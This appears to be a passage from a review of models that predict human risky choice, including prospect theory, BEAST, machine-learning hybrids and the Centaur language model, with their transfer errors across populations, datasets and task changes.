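Feedback makes people more sensitive to regret. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) gives a set of parameters for BEAST in which people imagine three outcomes and the noise has a standard deviation of 7. If someone considering the 150/100 bet imagines one win and two losses, the average is −16.7. Adding the expected value of +25 gives +8.3, so the person will usually accept. If all three are losses, the average is −100, which gives −75 after adding the expected value, and the person refuses. Pessimism makes refusal more likely, so BEAST can produce behaviour that looks like loss aversion without a parameter for it.

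Erev and colleagues developed BEAST on 90 problems, then invited other researchers to beat it on problems whose results nobody had seen. Of the 25 entries, three were versions of prospect theory and seven relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning. The top 12 were all variants of BEAST. The entry by Cohen and Cohen, in *DC44*, had an error of 0.0088, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST. A standard neural network trained only on the raw gambles had an error of 0.0739, or a typical miss of about 27 percentage points.

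Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, compared BEAST with prospect theory on 48 new problems without feedback. BEAST's error was 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for the better version of cumulative prospect theory. From these errors, they calculated that one would have to observe about 15 people before the average of their choices predicted the next person better than BEAST does, and about 7 to do better than prospect theory. BEAST had more data to learn from, including choices made after feedback, but its main assumptions are about feedback, so problems without feedback should have put it at a disadvantage.

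With the full 2021 dataset, the context-dependent network overtook BEAST. Ho and Griffiths explain the earlier result by the trade-off between bias and variance. In their account, a model with well-chosen assumptions does best with only 90 problems, but those assumptions become less useful as data accumulate.

Bourgin and colleagues combined psychological theory with machine learning. They ran BEAST on about 100,000 computer-generated problems, trained a neural network to reproduce its predictions, and then continued the training on human choices in very small steps. They call the result a cognitive model prior, because the network starts from a psychological theory and departs from it only where human choices differ from its predictions. This reduced the error on the competition problems to 0.0053.

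On choices13k, the benefit of starting from BEAST depended on the amount of training data. With 1% of the training set, about 100 problems, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one that started from random settings. With the full training set, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. The comparison slightly favors the BEAST network, because the choices13k problems came from the same computer-generated set as its earlier training problems. It had therefore probably already been trained on the test problems with BEAST's answers, though not with people's.

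Other researchers supply BEAST's predictions to a learning algorithm as an extra input, as in the later hybrid BEAST-GB. Plonsky and colleagues report that all seven hybrid entries in a 2018 competition, including the winner, used BEAST or a close variant this way. The one entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th of 20.

### What the gain amounts to

Out of 1,000 new problems, learned prospect theory predicts the wrong majority choice in about 177 and the context-dependent network in about 152, which is about one-seventh fewer errors. Anyone who needs only a rough forecast of what most people will choose would lose little by using prospect theory. Still, the network's gain of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy is large by the standards of the field. By comparison, adding probability weighting to the learned utility curve, which already allows for loss aversion, raises accuracy by less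 than one point, from 81.41% to 82.33%.

Sampling noise also limits the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose 52% of the population would choose A, and 16 people make five independent choices each. B would win a majority about a third of the time by chance. The real figure is higher because people tend to repeat their own choices. Even a perfect model would therefore miss many close problems, so the network has gained more of the achievable improvement than the raw percentages suggest.

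More recent work supports the view that prospect theory's structure limits its accuracy. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search through possible formulas on the same dataset. The search found a version of prospect theory with 82.4% accuracy, almost the same as the learned curves. Two very different methods of improving the curves therefore fell more than two percentage points short of the network that considers both gambles together. The comparison is approximate because the paper counts 8,931 problems, not 9,831.

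All of the 2021 accuracy figures come from held-out problems in a single data collection. The same generator produced the training and test problems, and the same kind of online participants answered them for the same pay. Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants, so the ranking of the models does not depend on one group of people. That is a weaker test than using a network fitted to one population to predict the choices of another, or of people who could lose real money. Networks trained on choices13k do noticeably worse on choices made in a laboratory.

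## Applying a fitted model to new people and new problems

People who use a model of choice to forecast or advise have usually fitted it to other people's answers to other questions. Researchers mostly test such models on held-out problems from the same data collection, which favours flexible learning algorithms. The ranking changes in tests on other populations and datasets. Theory-based models with few parameters do better when the problems change, but both theories and learning algorithms lose accuracy when people start answering the same problems differently.

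### The same pattern with different numbers

The main patterns of prospect theory appear in most places where researchers have looked for them. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to about 4,100 people in 19 countries. They replicated 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker than in the original. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, surveyed people in 53 countries and found that the average respondent in every country avoided risk when facing gains and sought it with losses, but the degree of risk aversion differed significantly between countries.

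Some forms of context dependence may be more consistent across countries than attitudes to risk. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, had 561 people learn the value of options by trying them. How much people valued an option depended on the options they had compared it with while learning, and this sometimes led them to choose the worse of two options later. The effect appeared in all 11 countries, whereas risk aversion varied between countries when people chose between gambles that were described to them.

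A pattern that holds everywhere tells a forecaster which way people will depart from expected value, but not how far. Suppose two populations both follow prospect theory with the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and differ only in γ, which controls how strongly people distort probabilities. The theory then predicts these cash equivalents for a chance of winning $100:

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Population with γ = 0.61 | Population with γ = 0.80 |
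|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $10.00 | $6.10 |
| 50% | $50 | $37.40 | $43.70 |
| 95% | $95 | $76.90 | $89.00 |

Both populations would pay more than the expected value for the long shot and less for the other two gambles, so a study that tested only the direction of the effect would count it as replicated. Yet a model fitted to the first population would underestimate what the second would pay for the 95% gamble by about $12. A successful replication therefore supports using the same formula in a new country, but not the same parameters.

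### Transfer error across 44 subject pools

To measure transfer error, Andrews and colleagues collected cash equivalents for gambles with two possible outcomes from 44 subject pools, reported in 14 papers. One study of risk preferences in different countries supplied 30 of the pools. Each pool had between 72 and 8,906 observations. The researchers converted all prizes to dollars of equal purchasing power.

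They compared expected utility and several versions of prospect theory with two "black boxes", algorithms that may predict well but are hard to interpret. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The other was kernel regression, which gives more weight to the answers people gave to similar gambles. The fullest version of prospect theory had four parameters: an exponent for gains, another for losses, and two numbers in the weighting function

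w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Here γ controls the curve's shape and δ its height. This version has no separate multiplier for loss aversion.

Andrews and colleagues first fitted each model to nine-tenths of a pool and tested it on the rest. Both black boxes had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but the margins were small.

| Model | Free parameters | Average error relative to the random forest |
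|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.21 |
| Exponents for gains and losses only | 2 | 1.22 |
| Probability weighting with γ only | 1 | 1.12 |
| Probability weighting with γ and δ | 2 | 1.08 |
| Full prospect theory | 4 | 1.06 |

The one parameter for distorted probabilities reduced the error more than the two parameters for the curvature of utility did. For gambles this simple, most of prospect theory's advantage over expected utility comes from probability weighting.

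They then fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. Raw errors are hard to compare across pools, because some pools faced larger prizes or disagreed more among themselves. The researchers therefore also reported a normalised transfer error:

normalised transfer error = (error on the new pool of a model fitted to the old pool) / (lowest error of any of the compared models when fitted to the new pool)

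A value of 1 means the transferred model does as well as the best of the models trained on the new pool's own data. A value of 2 means its error is twice as large. Across pairs, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the measure were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. Both models can therefore transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest does much worse in its bad cases.

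These percentiles also give a forecast for a pool that nobody has studied. A 45th pool would bring the number of ordered pairs to 45 × 44, and the researchers already know the errors for 44 × 43 of them, a share of 43/45. If the new pool is a random draw from the same population of pools, the error of a random transfer to it will fall below the observed 95th percentile with a probability of at least 0.95 × 43/45, or about 91%, and between the 5th and 95th percentiles with a probability of at least 81%.

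The assumption of a random draw may fail, for instance if researchers run experiments where they expect strong effects. Andrews and colleagues therefore let the new pool come from a different population and calculated each model's worst case for any given limit on how much the populations could differ. From the median upwards, prospect theory's worst case was never higher than the forest's.

They also compared each transferred model with the same model refitted to the new pool. By this measure, the gap between the black boxes and the economic models was even wider, so collecting new data and refitting is likely to help a random forest more than prospect theory.

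Wu (2026) presents a later version of the study, written with the same colleagues, in *Computational Methods in Economics* and reaches the same conclusion. The later version normalises the error by dividing by the error of the same model refitted to the new data, instead of the best error of any model, so its values are not comparable with the range of 1.02 to 6.42.

### Why new gambles separate the models

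A random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it cannot predict a value outside the range of those answers. Suppose a researcher trains one on the median cash equivalents for the five $100 gambles that Tversky and Kahneman's students valued. The highest was $78, so the forest would value an even chance of $1,000 at no more than $78. Prospect theory with the median parameters from 1992 gives $374, because with a power function, multiplying every prize by ten multiplies the cash equivalent by ten. People's answers may not scale in exact proportion, but $374 is a much more plausible guess.

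Using only the 30 pools from *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) removes this problem. People in 29 of the 30 countries valued the same 27 gambles, and people in the other country valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis with these pools alone, the models' ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable.

A short calculation shows why. Let m_A be the average answer to a gamble in country A and m_B the average in country B. A model that fits country A well predicts roughly m_A for that gamble, whether it is a forest or prospect theory. Its expected squared error on someone in country B is

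E[(y − m_A)²] = Var_B(y) + (m_B − m_A)²

The first term is the disagreement among people in country B, which no model can remove if its only input is the gamble. The second is the response shift between the countries. Neither term depends on the kind of model, so prospect theory has no advantage here over a table of country A's averages.

The forest's greater flexibility probably doesn't explain why it transfers badly. If it were learning quirks of its training pool, it should also have done worse between the 30 countries. Prospect theory is also very flexible for two-outcome gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test of how closely a model can fit randomly generated patterns of answers. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it does no better than a simple baseline. A popular version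 of prospect theory scored 0.28.

A score this low means that prospect theory could have fitted many patterns that people don't show, so its good fit to two-outcome gambles is weak evidence that its account of them is right. The theory transfers to new gambles partly because the parameters estimated on one set of gambles also determine its predictions for every other gamble. A forest has no such link between the gambles it was trained on and new ones. According to Liang, prospect theory becomes more restrictive as the number of possible outcomes grows, so a good fit to gambles with more outcomes would be better evidence for it.

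Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's for each pair of pools. They used features of the gambles and the sample sizes, but none of the participants' answers. This cut the squared prediction error by 70% compared with always guessing the same ratio. Most of the improvement came from features of the training gambles, and using only those of the test gambles barely reduced the error.

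The best single predictor of how the forest's error compared with prospect theory's was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. When trained on one of the three pools where it did not vary, the forest had, on average, about 5.5 times the error of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other training pools. Only 129 of the 1,892 training-test pairs use those three pools for training, but by these averages they account for about two-fifths of the forest's excess error.

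Much of the forest's disadvantage comes from narrow training data, since training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap. The result for 44 pools does not show that a network trained on choices13k would do badly on new gambles of the same general kind, because the thousands of varied problems in that dataset make extrapolation much less necessary. The network might still do badly on gambles with far larger prizes or in a format missing from its training data.

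The evidence is also narrow because all of these gambles had just two outcomes. Liang notes that a model that predicts well for such gambles may do less well for more complex ones. She points to similar evidence from a different field, where Gechter and colleagues found that structural economic models gave better recommendations than black boxes for cash-transfer programmes in new places. But she thinks more empirical work is needed to establish how broadly the pattern applies.

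### Searching for problems that a model gets wrong

Researchers can deliberately look for new problems that expose a model's errors. Liang describes how she and Fudenberg did this for a simple model of games, in which each player picks the best response to an opponent who moves at random. The model predicted existing laboratory data very well. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to estimate the model's accuracy from a game's payoffs. They then generated many new games, selected those with low estimated accuracy, and had people play them. The model predicted play in these games poorly, although people's choices followed consistent patterns.

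In a related exercise, Fudenberg and Liang examined the games where a learning algorithm predicted correctly and the simple model did not. The algorithm helped them find these games, but they had to work out for themselves that people in them were acting as if they were risk averse. Once they added risk aversion to the simple model, it matched the algorithm on the existing data and continued to predict well in other games.

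Mullainathan and Rambachan built a similar procedure for expected utility theory. It searches for small changes to a problem that barely affect the theory's prediction but substantially change what people do. The procedure rediscovered the Allais paradox, a violation much like the one in the money managers' bets on the Dow Jones index. It also produced violations that nobody had documented before, and experimental participants violated the theory on the generated problems.

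These methods show where a model fit well only because the selected problems were favourable to it. They are less useful for anticipating a response shift, because any data the search uses come from people already studied.

### From the laboratory to online workers

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) examined a response shift between two well-known datasets of choices between gambles. One was CPC15, the laboratory data from the competition that BEAST came from, and the other was choices13k. The researchers trained models on one dataset or the other and tested them on both. They also used data from a second competition, CPC18, whose organisers ran new problems at the same two Israeli universities as CPC15.

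The table shows mean squared errors on test problems, multiplied by 100. CPC18 changed the format of some gambles, so the figures cover only gambles in the earlier format.

| Model | Training data | CPC15 (laboratory) | CPC18 (laboratory) | choices13k (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Network started from BEAST | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest with psychological features | CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
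| Network started from BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Context-dependent network | choices13k | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.33 |

The network trained on laboratory data predicts the share of people choosing a gamble with a typical error of about 7 percentage points on CPC15. Its error on CPC18 is 8 points, so it predicts well on new problems when recruitment and procedure stay much the same. On choices13k, which was collected online, its error rises to about 17 points. BEAST's error rises less, from about 10 points on CPC15 to about 16 on choices13k, so the two models have similar errors there.

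Training on choices13k and testing on laboratory data also increases the error. On both sets of laboratory problems, the network trained on CPC15 predicts better than any model trained on choices13k, even though choices13k contains roughly 100 times as many problems. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how the people in it behave, but it does not reduce the differences between them and other people.

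The context-dependent network, which follows the most flexible design of Peterson and colleagues, was at some disadvantage in this comparison because its inputs omit whether a gamble's probabilities are unknown and whether people receive feedback. Peterson and colleagues had excluded the problems where this information matters, but Thomas and colleagues kept them. But the disadvantage applies to all three test sets, so it does not by itself explain why the network did worse in the laboratory than online.

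The two datasets share too few problems to compare people's answers directly, so Thomas and colleagues compared the predictions of two networks, one trained on each dataset, for all the choices13k problems. The basic description of the gambles explained only 12% of the variance in the difference between the two networks' predictions. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%. The best single predictors all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. When one gamble was clearly better, the laboratory network predicted that nearly everyone would choose it. The online network predicted that fewer people would, and the gap widened as the advantage became clearer.

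Stochastically dominated gambles provided the strongest clue, because differences in risk aversion cannot explain why anyone would choose them. People mostly choose them because of inattention, misunderstanding or a misleading description. In 95% of the CPC15 problems where one gamble dominates the other, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time, compared with a range of 62% to 97% in choices13k. Such problems make up 16% of choices13k, so these errors noticeably affect a model trained on that dataset.

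### How much of the difference is noise

Thomas and colleagues then asked whether the online choices could be laboratory choices with added noise. In their model, a fraction g of participants choose at random. The others follow the laboratory network, but with the log-odds of each prediction multiplied by a factor f below 1:

P_online = (1 − g) × logistic(f × log-odds of P_lab) + g × 0.5

The estimates were 0.276 for g and 0.624 for f. The calculation below is for a problem where the laboratory network predicts that 95% will choose gamble A.

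- The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Multiplying by 0.624 gives 1.84.
- The logistic function turns 1.84 back into a probability of 86%.
- Combining 72.4% of people at 86% with 27.6% at 50% gives about 76%.

A laboratory prediction of 60% becomes about 55%. The correction is therefore largest, in percentage points, where laboratory participants almost all agree.

Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of A against B are β(V_A − V_B), so multiplying them by f = 0.624 is the same as reducing β by 38% and leaving all the values unchanged. On this interpretation, the online workers want much the same things as the students but choose less consistently.

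Adding the noise reduced the laboratory network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53. This closes about 70% of the gap to 1.00, the error of the same type of network trained on the online data. That is impressive for two parameters, but Thomas and colleagues estimated both on the choices13k training data, so the result is not a blind forecast. The same correction raised the error on the laboratory data, CPC15, from 0.53 to 1.43, so it describes how the two populations differ and does not improve forecasts for every population.

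The estimate of g also doesn't show that 27.6% of the workers were guessing. The datasets contain only the share of choices that went to each gamble, and those shares would look the same if everyone guessed 27.6% of the time. The distinction matters for collecting better data, because a researcher can remove careless participants but not occasional lapses by the rest.

The settings differed in several other ways that could have changed people's responses. The laboratory participants were students in Israel, who each made 750 decisions and earned about 45 shekels on average. The online participants were workers in the United States, who each faced fewer problems and earned much less. No comparison of the two datasets can separate the effects of country, pay, occupation and supervision.

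It is also unclear whether the laboratory data are the more accurate record of how people choose. Thomas and colleagues cite one study that found online workers behaved much like laboratory participants but more variably, and a meta-analysis that reached a far more pessimistic conclusion about online data. They also cite evidence that laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions and that online workers did better on one attention check.

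These findings bear on the 2021 comparison of theories, in which the context-dependent network predicted choices13k best. The network partly learned how often these workers made mistakes. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories has a fixed probability of choosing a plainly worse gamble, which they estimated from the same workers and which would probably be too high for people in a laboratory.

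Context dependence may still have been more than noise, because Peterson and colleagues also fitted their version of prospect theory to the online data, so its consistency parameter could adjust to noisy choices too. But a logistic rule adjusts to noise by lowering the odds of choosing the better gamble in every problem, and it cannot represent a constant rate of guessing when one gamble is clearly better. A flexible network can, which might explain part of its lead. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the more constrained models would transfer better.

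### Combining theory with learning

The transfer tests suggest that a psychological theory can help a network predict choices when conditions change. Bourgin and colleagues found that starting a network from BEAST's predictions made almost no difference once it had all the choices13k data. Thomas and colleagues found the same for the context-dependent design, which had an error of 1.34 on choices13k when started from BEAST and 1.33 when started from random settings. But starting from BEAST reduced the same network's error from 2.01 to 1.83 on CPC15 and from 2.24 to 1.95 on CPC18. Two networks that are almost equally accurate on the data they were trained for can therefore differ in accuracy on other data.

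This is not a pure test of the theory, because BEAST's parameters were fitted to CPC15. A network that starts from BEAST has therefore indirectly learned something about laboratory participants. The improvement could come from BEAST's psychological assumptions, the laboratory data used to fit its parameters, or both.

BEAST-GB uses the theory throughout, not only as a starting point. It feeds BEAST's prediction, descriptions of the gambles, and other psychological features into gradient boosting, an algorithm that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Where BEAST is accurate, the trees have little to correct. BEAST-GB won the CPC18 competition, whose problems came from three experiments with 240 participants each.

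In their 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB also predicted choices in large datasets better than neural networks and dozens of behavioural models. In experimental contexts absent from its training data, it did better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses people's observed choices in one context to predict choices in another. This comparison is demanding because observed choices contain no error from a wrong theory. They do contain sampling error, however, and a model that draws on many problems can average some of it out.

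The success of BEAST-GB suggests that a forecaster can combine a theory with a learning algorithm, but it does not show that such a hybrid can predict response shifts. BEAST itself, when fitted to laboratory choices, had an error of 2.53 on choices13k, and a learning algorithm that corrects it using laboratory choices has no information about how online workers differ. The transfer tests suggest using a theory, alone or in a hybrid, when the new problems fall outside the range of the training data. If the problems are familiar but the people or the setting is new, the forecaster needs some choices made under the new conditions.

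How many parameters to re-estimate from those choices depends on what has changed. If the new people differ only in how carefully they choose, re-estimating g and f may be enough. But the noise correction can only move a prediction towards 50%, never past it, so it cannot turn a predicted refusal into a predicted acceptance. In the earlier gamble, an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, people with a loss aversion of 2.25 would accept about 8% of the time and people with a loss aversion of 1.2 about 58% of the time. Adding noise cannot raise the forecast from 8% to 58%, so a forecaster moving from the first group to the second would have to re-estimate loss aversion.

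## Language models trained to predict human choices

The models described so far take numbers as input, such as payoffs and probabilities. But people often choose between options described in words, and their choices also depend on instructions and earlier experience that are hard to reduce to a few numbers. A language model can take all of this as text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this to build Centaur, which they say can predict behaviour in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words.

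### Turning experiments into text

Centaur's training dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as text, with one document for each participant's whole session. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reproduces part of one. The instructions explain that the participant will plant trees in two gardens, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it. The document then describes each trial. In one, the participant sees a tree with few branches and many leaves, presses J, gets no points, and learns that planting it would have earned 50.

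Centaur predicts each key press from all the text before it, including the person's earlier choices and their results. Training counts only errors in predicting the person's responses, so the model does not learn to complete the instructions.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, and left its roughly 70 billion parameters unchanged. They added a small correction to each layer, a technique called low-rank adaptation. If X is a layer's input and W its original weights, the new output is

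Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training adjusts only L₁ and L₂, and α scales their effect. L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so in a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs they hold about 131,000 numbers together, compared with about 67 million in W. Across the whole model, the added parameters amount to 0.15% of the original count.

### New participants and new experiments

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, so lower scores are better. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with 14 hand-built models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. The table also covers three experiments that are not in Psych-101. The percentage in brackets is the probability that would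 produce the same score if a model gave it to every actual response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the hand-built models in all but one experiment, but the comparison favours Centaur. Each hand-built model had one set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions. Researchers usually fit hand-built models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

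That adjustment can account for the whole advantage. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each response without seeing the person's other responses, both on choices13k and on an experiment about earlier and later rewards. It then did only about as well as the hand-built models. So Centaur may be very useful for predicting people whose earlier choices are on record, but it is less useful for predicting strangers.

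The easiest of the three new experiments changed only the story of a task in Psych-101. In the original task, people choose spaceships to fly to planets in search of treasure, and the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur's lead over the hand-built model was about as large as it had been with new participants.

The next experiment, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a task in which people choose between two sources of reward. Psych-101 has experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The hand-built model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from giving each option a probability of one third. Its parameters came from the two-option task, so this score measures how badly those parameters transferred, not how well the model could describe Maggie's farm after refitting.

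The hardest test used logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test, a domain the researchers had deliberately excluded from Psych-101. They had no hand-built model for comparison. Centaur beat Llama, but questions on that test normally have five answers. If the experiment kept that format, giving each answer equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65, so the result is weak evidence that Centaur could tell which answers people would pick.

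All three experiments test problem shifts. The evidence on response shifts is weaker, because the held-out participants came from the same experiments as the training participants. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards Western, educated and rich populations. They hope to add details such as age and personality so that a later model can capture individual differences.

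### Predictions that survive misleading instructions

Liu and Ding suspected that Centaur relied on statistical patterns in the responses and not on an understanding of each task. An earlier study by Xie and Zhu had removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted much better than the hand-built models. Liu and Ding went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

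- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of trials.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur still beat the hand-built models on all four tasks when it was given either no instructions or misleading ones, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices.

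The result with misleading instructions can be interpreted another way. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, not to obey instructions, and a good predictor should soon discount an instruction to always press J if the record shows that the participant does not. The result with only the choices is harder to dismiss. The choices contain no information about the options or rewards, so the model can only use regularities such as how often a person repeats the last response. Beating a hand-built model is therefore not enough to show that Centaur has understood a task. But Centaur did use the rest of the text, since its predictions were significantly better with the original documents in every task.

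Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested this outside psychology, using nine studies in which people read computer code and then, for example, predicted its output or rated its readability. Centaur scored 1.63 and Llama 1.85 (lower is better), and Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies. Its advantage disappeared in two of the three studies of code patterns known to confuse readers, and Llama was slightly better in one of those two.

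Lehmen and colleagues then removed parts of the text and measured the gap between the two models in standard deviations.

| Text available | Centaur's advantage over Llama |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.17 |
| No earlier trials or answers | 0.43 |
| No code | 0.13 |
| No task description | 0.13 |

Removing the earlier answers worsened Llama's predictions more than Centaur's, while removing the code or the description worsened Centaur's more. Training on Psych-101 thus seems to have made Centaur rely less on response patterns than Llama does. Yet Centaur's advantage rose sharply when the researchers removed all three kinds of information, probably because Centaur had learned that participants often answer with a single character. The study included no hand-built models, so it does not address Liu and Ding's point that response patterns alone can be enough to beat such models.

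### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine changes. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same model makes the choices itself, it never switches. Namazova and colleagues used this difference between predicting choices and making them to test whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. Binz and colleagues had proposed using it that way to try out experimental designs.

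The first task had two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and the probabilities swapped after 50 trials. A standard learning model, not people, generated the data to predict. Centaur predicted this data better than Llama did. But when Centaur and Llama made their own choices, Llama adapted to the swap more like the learning model did, and in some runs Centaur kept choosing the same machine to the end.

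In the second task, people had either one or six free choices between two machines. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices did not show this effect. By contrast, Binz and colleagues had reported that in simulations of the same task, Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people did and earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an estimated exploration parameter, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the better machine was chosen at each stage, which can differ even when average rewards match.

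The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. The task was not in Psych-101, and a specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

These failures matter for forecasting. A planner who wants to predict how people will respond to a new scheme over several months has no record of their choices under it, so the model has to generate the whole sequence of choices. Any error in an early choice becomes part of the input for later ones.

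### A model without a theory

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that even accurate prediction would not be an explanation. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Missing limits are also a problem for prediction, because a model without a human memory limit may predict well on tasks within that limit and badly on tasks beyond it.

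Binz and colleagues had already partly answered the last objection by arguing that an opaque model can help researchers find a theory. They used an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then inspected ten choices that Centaur had predicted much better than this rule did.

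In one such case, the most and least reliable experts liked product A, and all except the most reliable liked product B. Counting favours B by 3 to 2, but people chose A. If the ratings instead have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in order of reliability, A wins by 1.125 to 0.875. The researchers therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two scores. If σ is the weight on the score that reflects reliability, A comes out ahead when

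0.25σ > 1 − σ, or σ > 0.8

This simple formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur. On a measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), it scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the tie-break rule. The researchers found and tested the formula on the same participants' choices, so it still needs a test on new data. Even so, the example shows how an opaque model can help show that a simple one is misspecified, much as flexible algorithms helped Fudenberg and Liang find risk aversion in games.

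### Small changes in wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. In one scenario, they changed a person's reason for cutting off a village elder's beard from shaming him to shaving him. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave the same task to four language models.

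| | People | Centaur | Llama | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in rating after rewording | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with people, original wording | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, new wording | – | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. On the original scenarios, all four models look like nearly perfect substitutes for human participants, so a researcher who tested only those scenarios would have seen no sign of the models' errors on the new ones.

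None of these models is recent, and newer ones may respond to such changes more reliably. The comparison between Centaur and Llama is more informative, because Centaur is Llama with additional training on ten million human choices from psychology experiments. The two did about equally well, so the additional training did not help the model respond to changes in meaning as people do.

### Lotteries described in words

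Language models have a clearer advantage when a problem contains no numbers. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky studied 1,000 choices between lotteries that a language model described without stating any payoff or probability. In one problem, option A pays 1 for certain, while option B pays 5 with a probability of 0.23 and otherwise 2. Anyone who sees the numbers should choose B. But participants read only that A was consistent without offering surprisingly high rewards, and that B would suit risk-takers hoping for a larger gain, so they could reasonably choose A.

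About 31 people answered each problem, with a bonus that depended on the lotteries they chose. Marantz and Plonsky trained several models on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100. The language model GPT-4o, fine-tuned directly on the choices without any behavioural theory, performed best. Its mean squared error was 0.0121, and it predicted the majority choice in 87% of the test problems. With 31 people per problem, sampling noise alone could produce an error of up to 0.0081, so there may be little room for improvement.

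The researchers also tried to draw on BEAST, the hand-built model that had done well on numerical gambles. In one version, a language model read the descriptions and judged, for example, which option had the better worst case. A standard statistical model then predicted choices from those judgements. This did worse than fine-tuning alone. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, which a reader has to guess from these descriptions.

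The ranking reversed on 1,039 numerical problems from choices13k, where BEAST-GB predicted better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o. A theory is therefore most useful when the input contains the quantities it is about. Fine-tuning's advantage may also be somewhat specific to this dataset, because a language model wrote all its descriptions and people may word things differently.

### Human-like choices without human-like trade-offs

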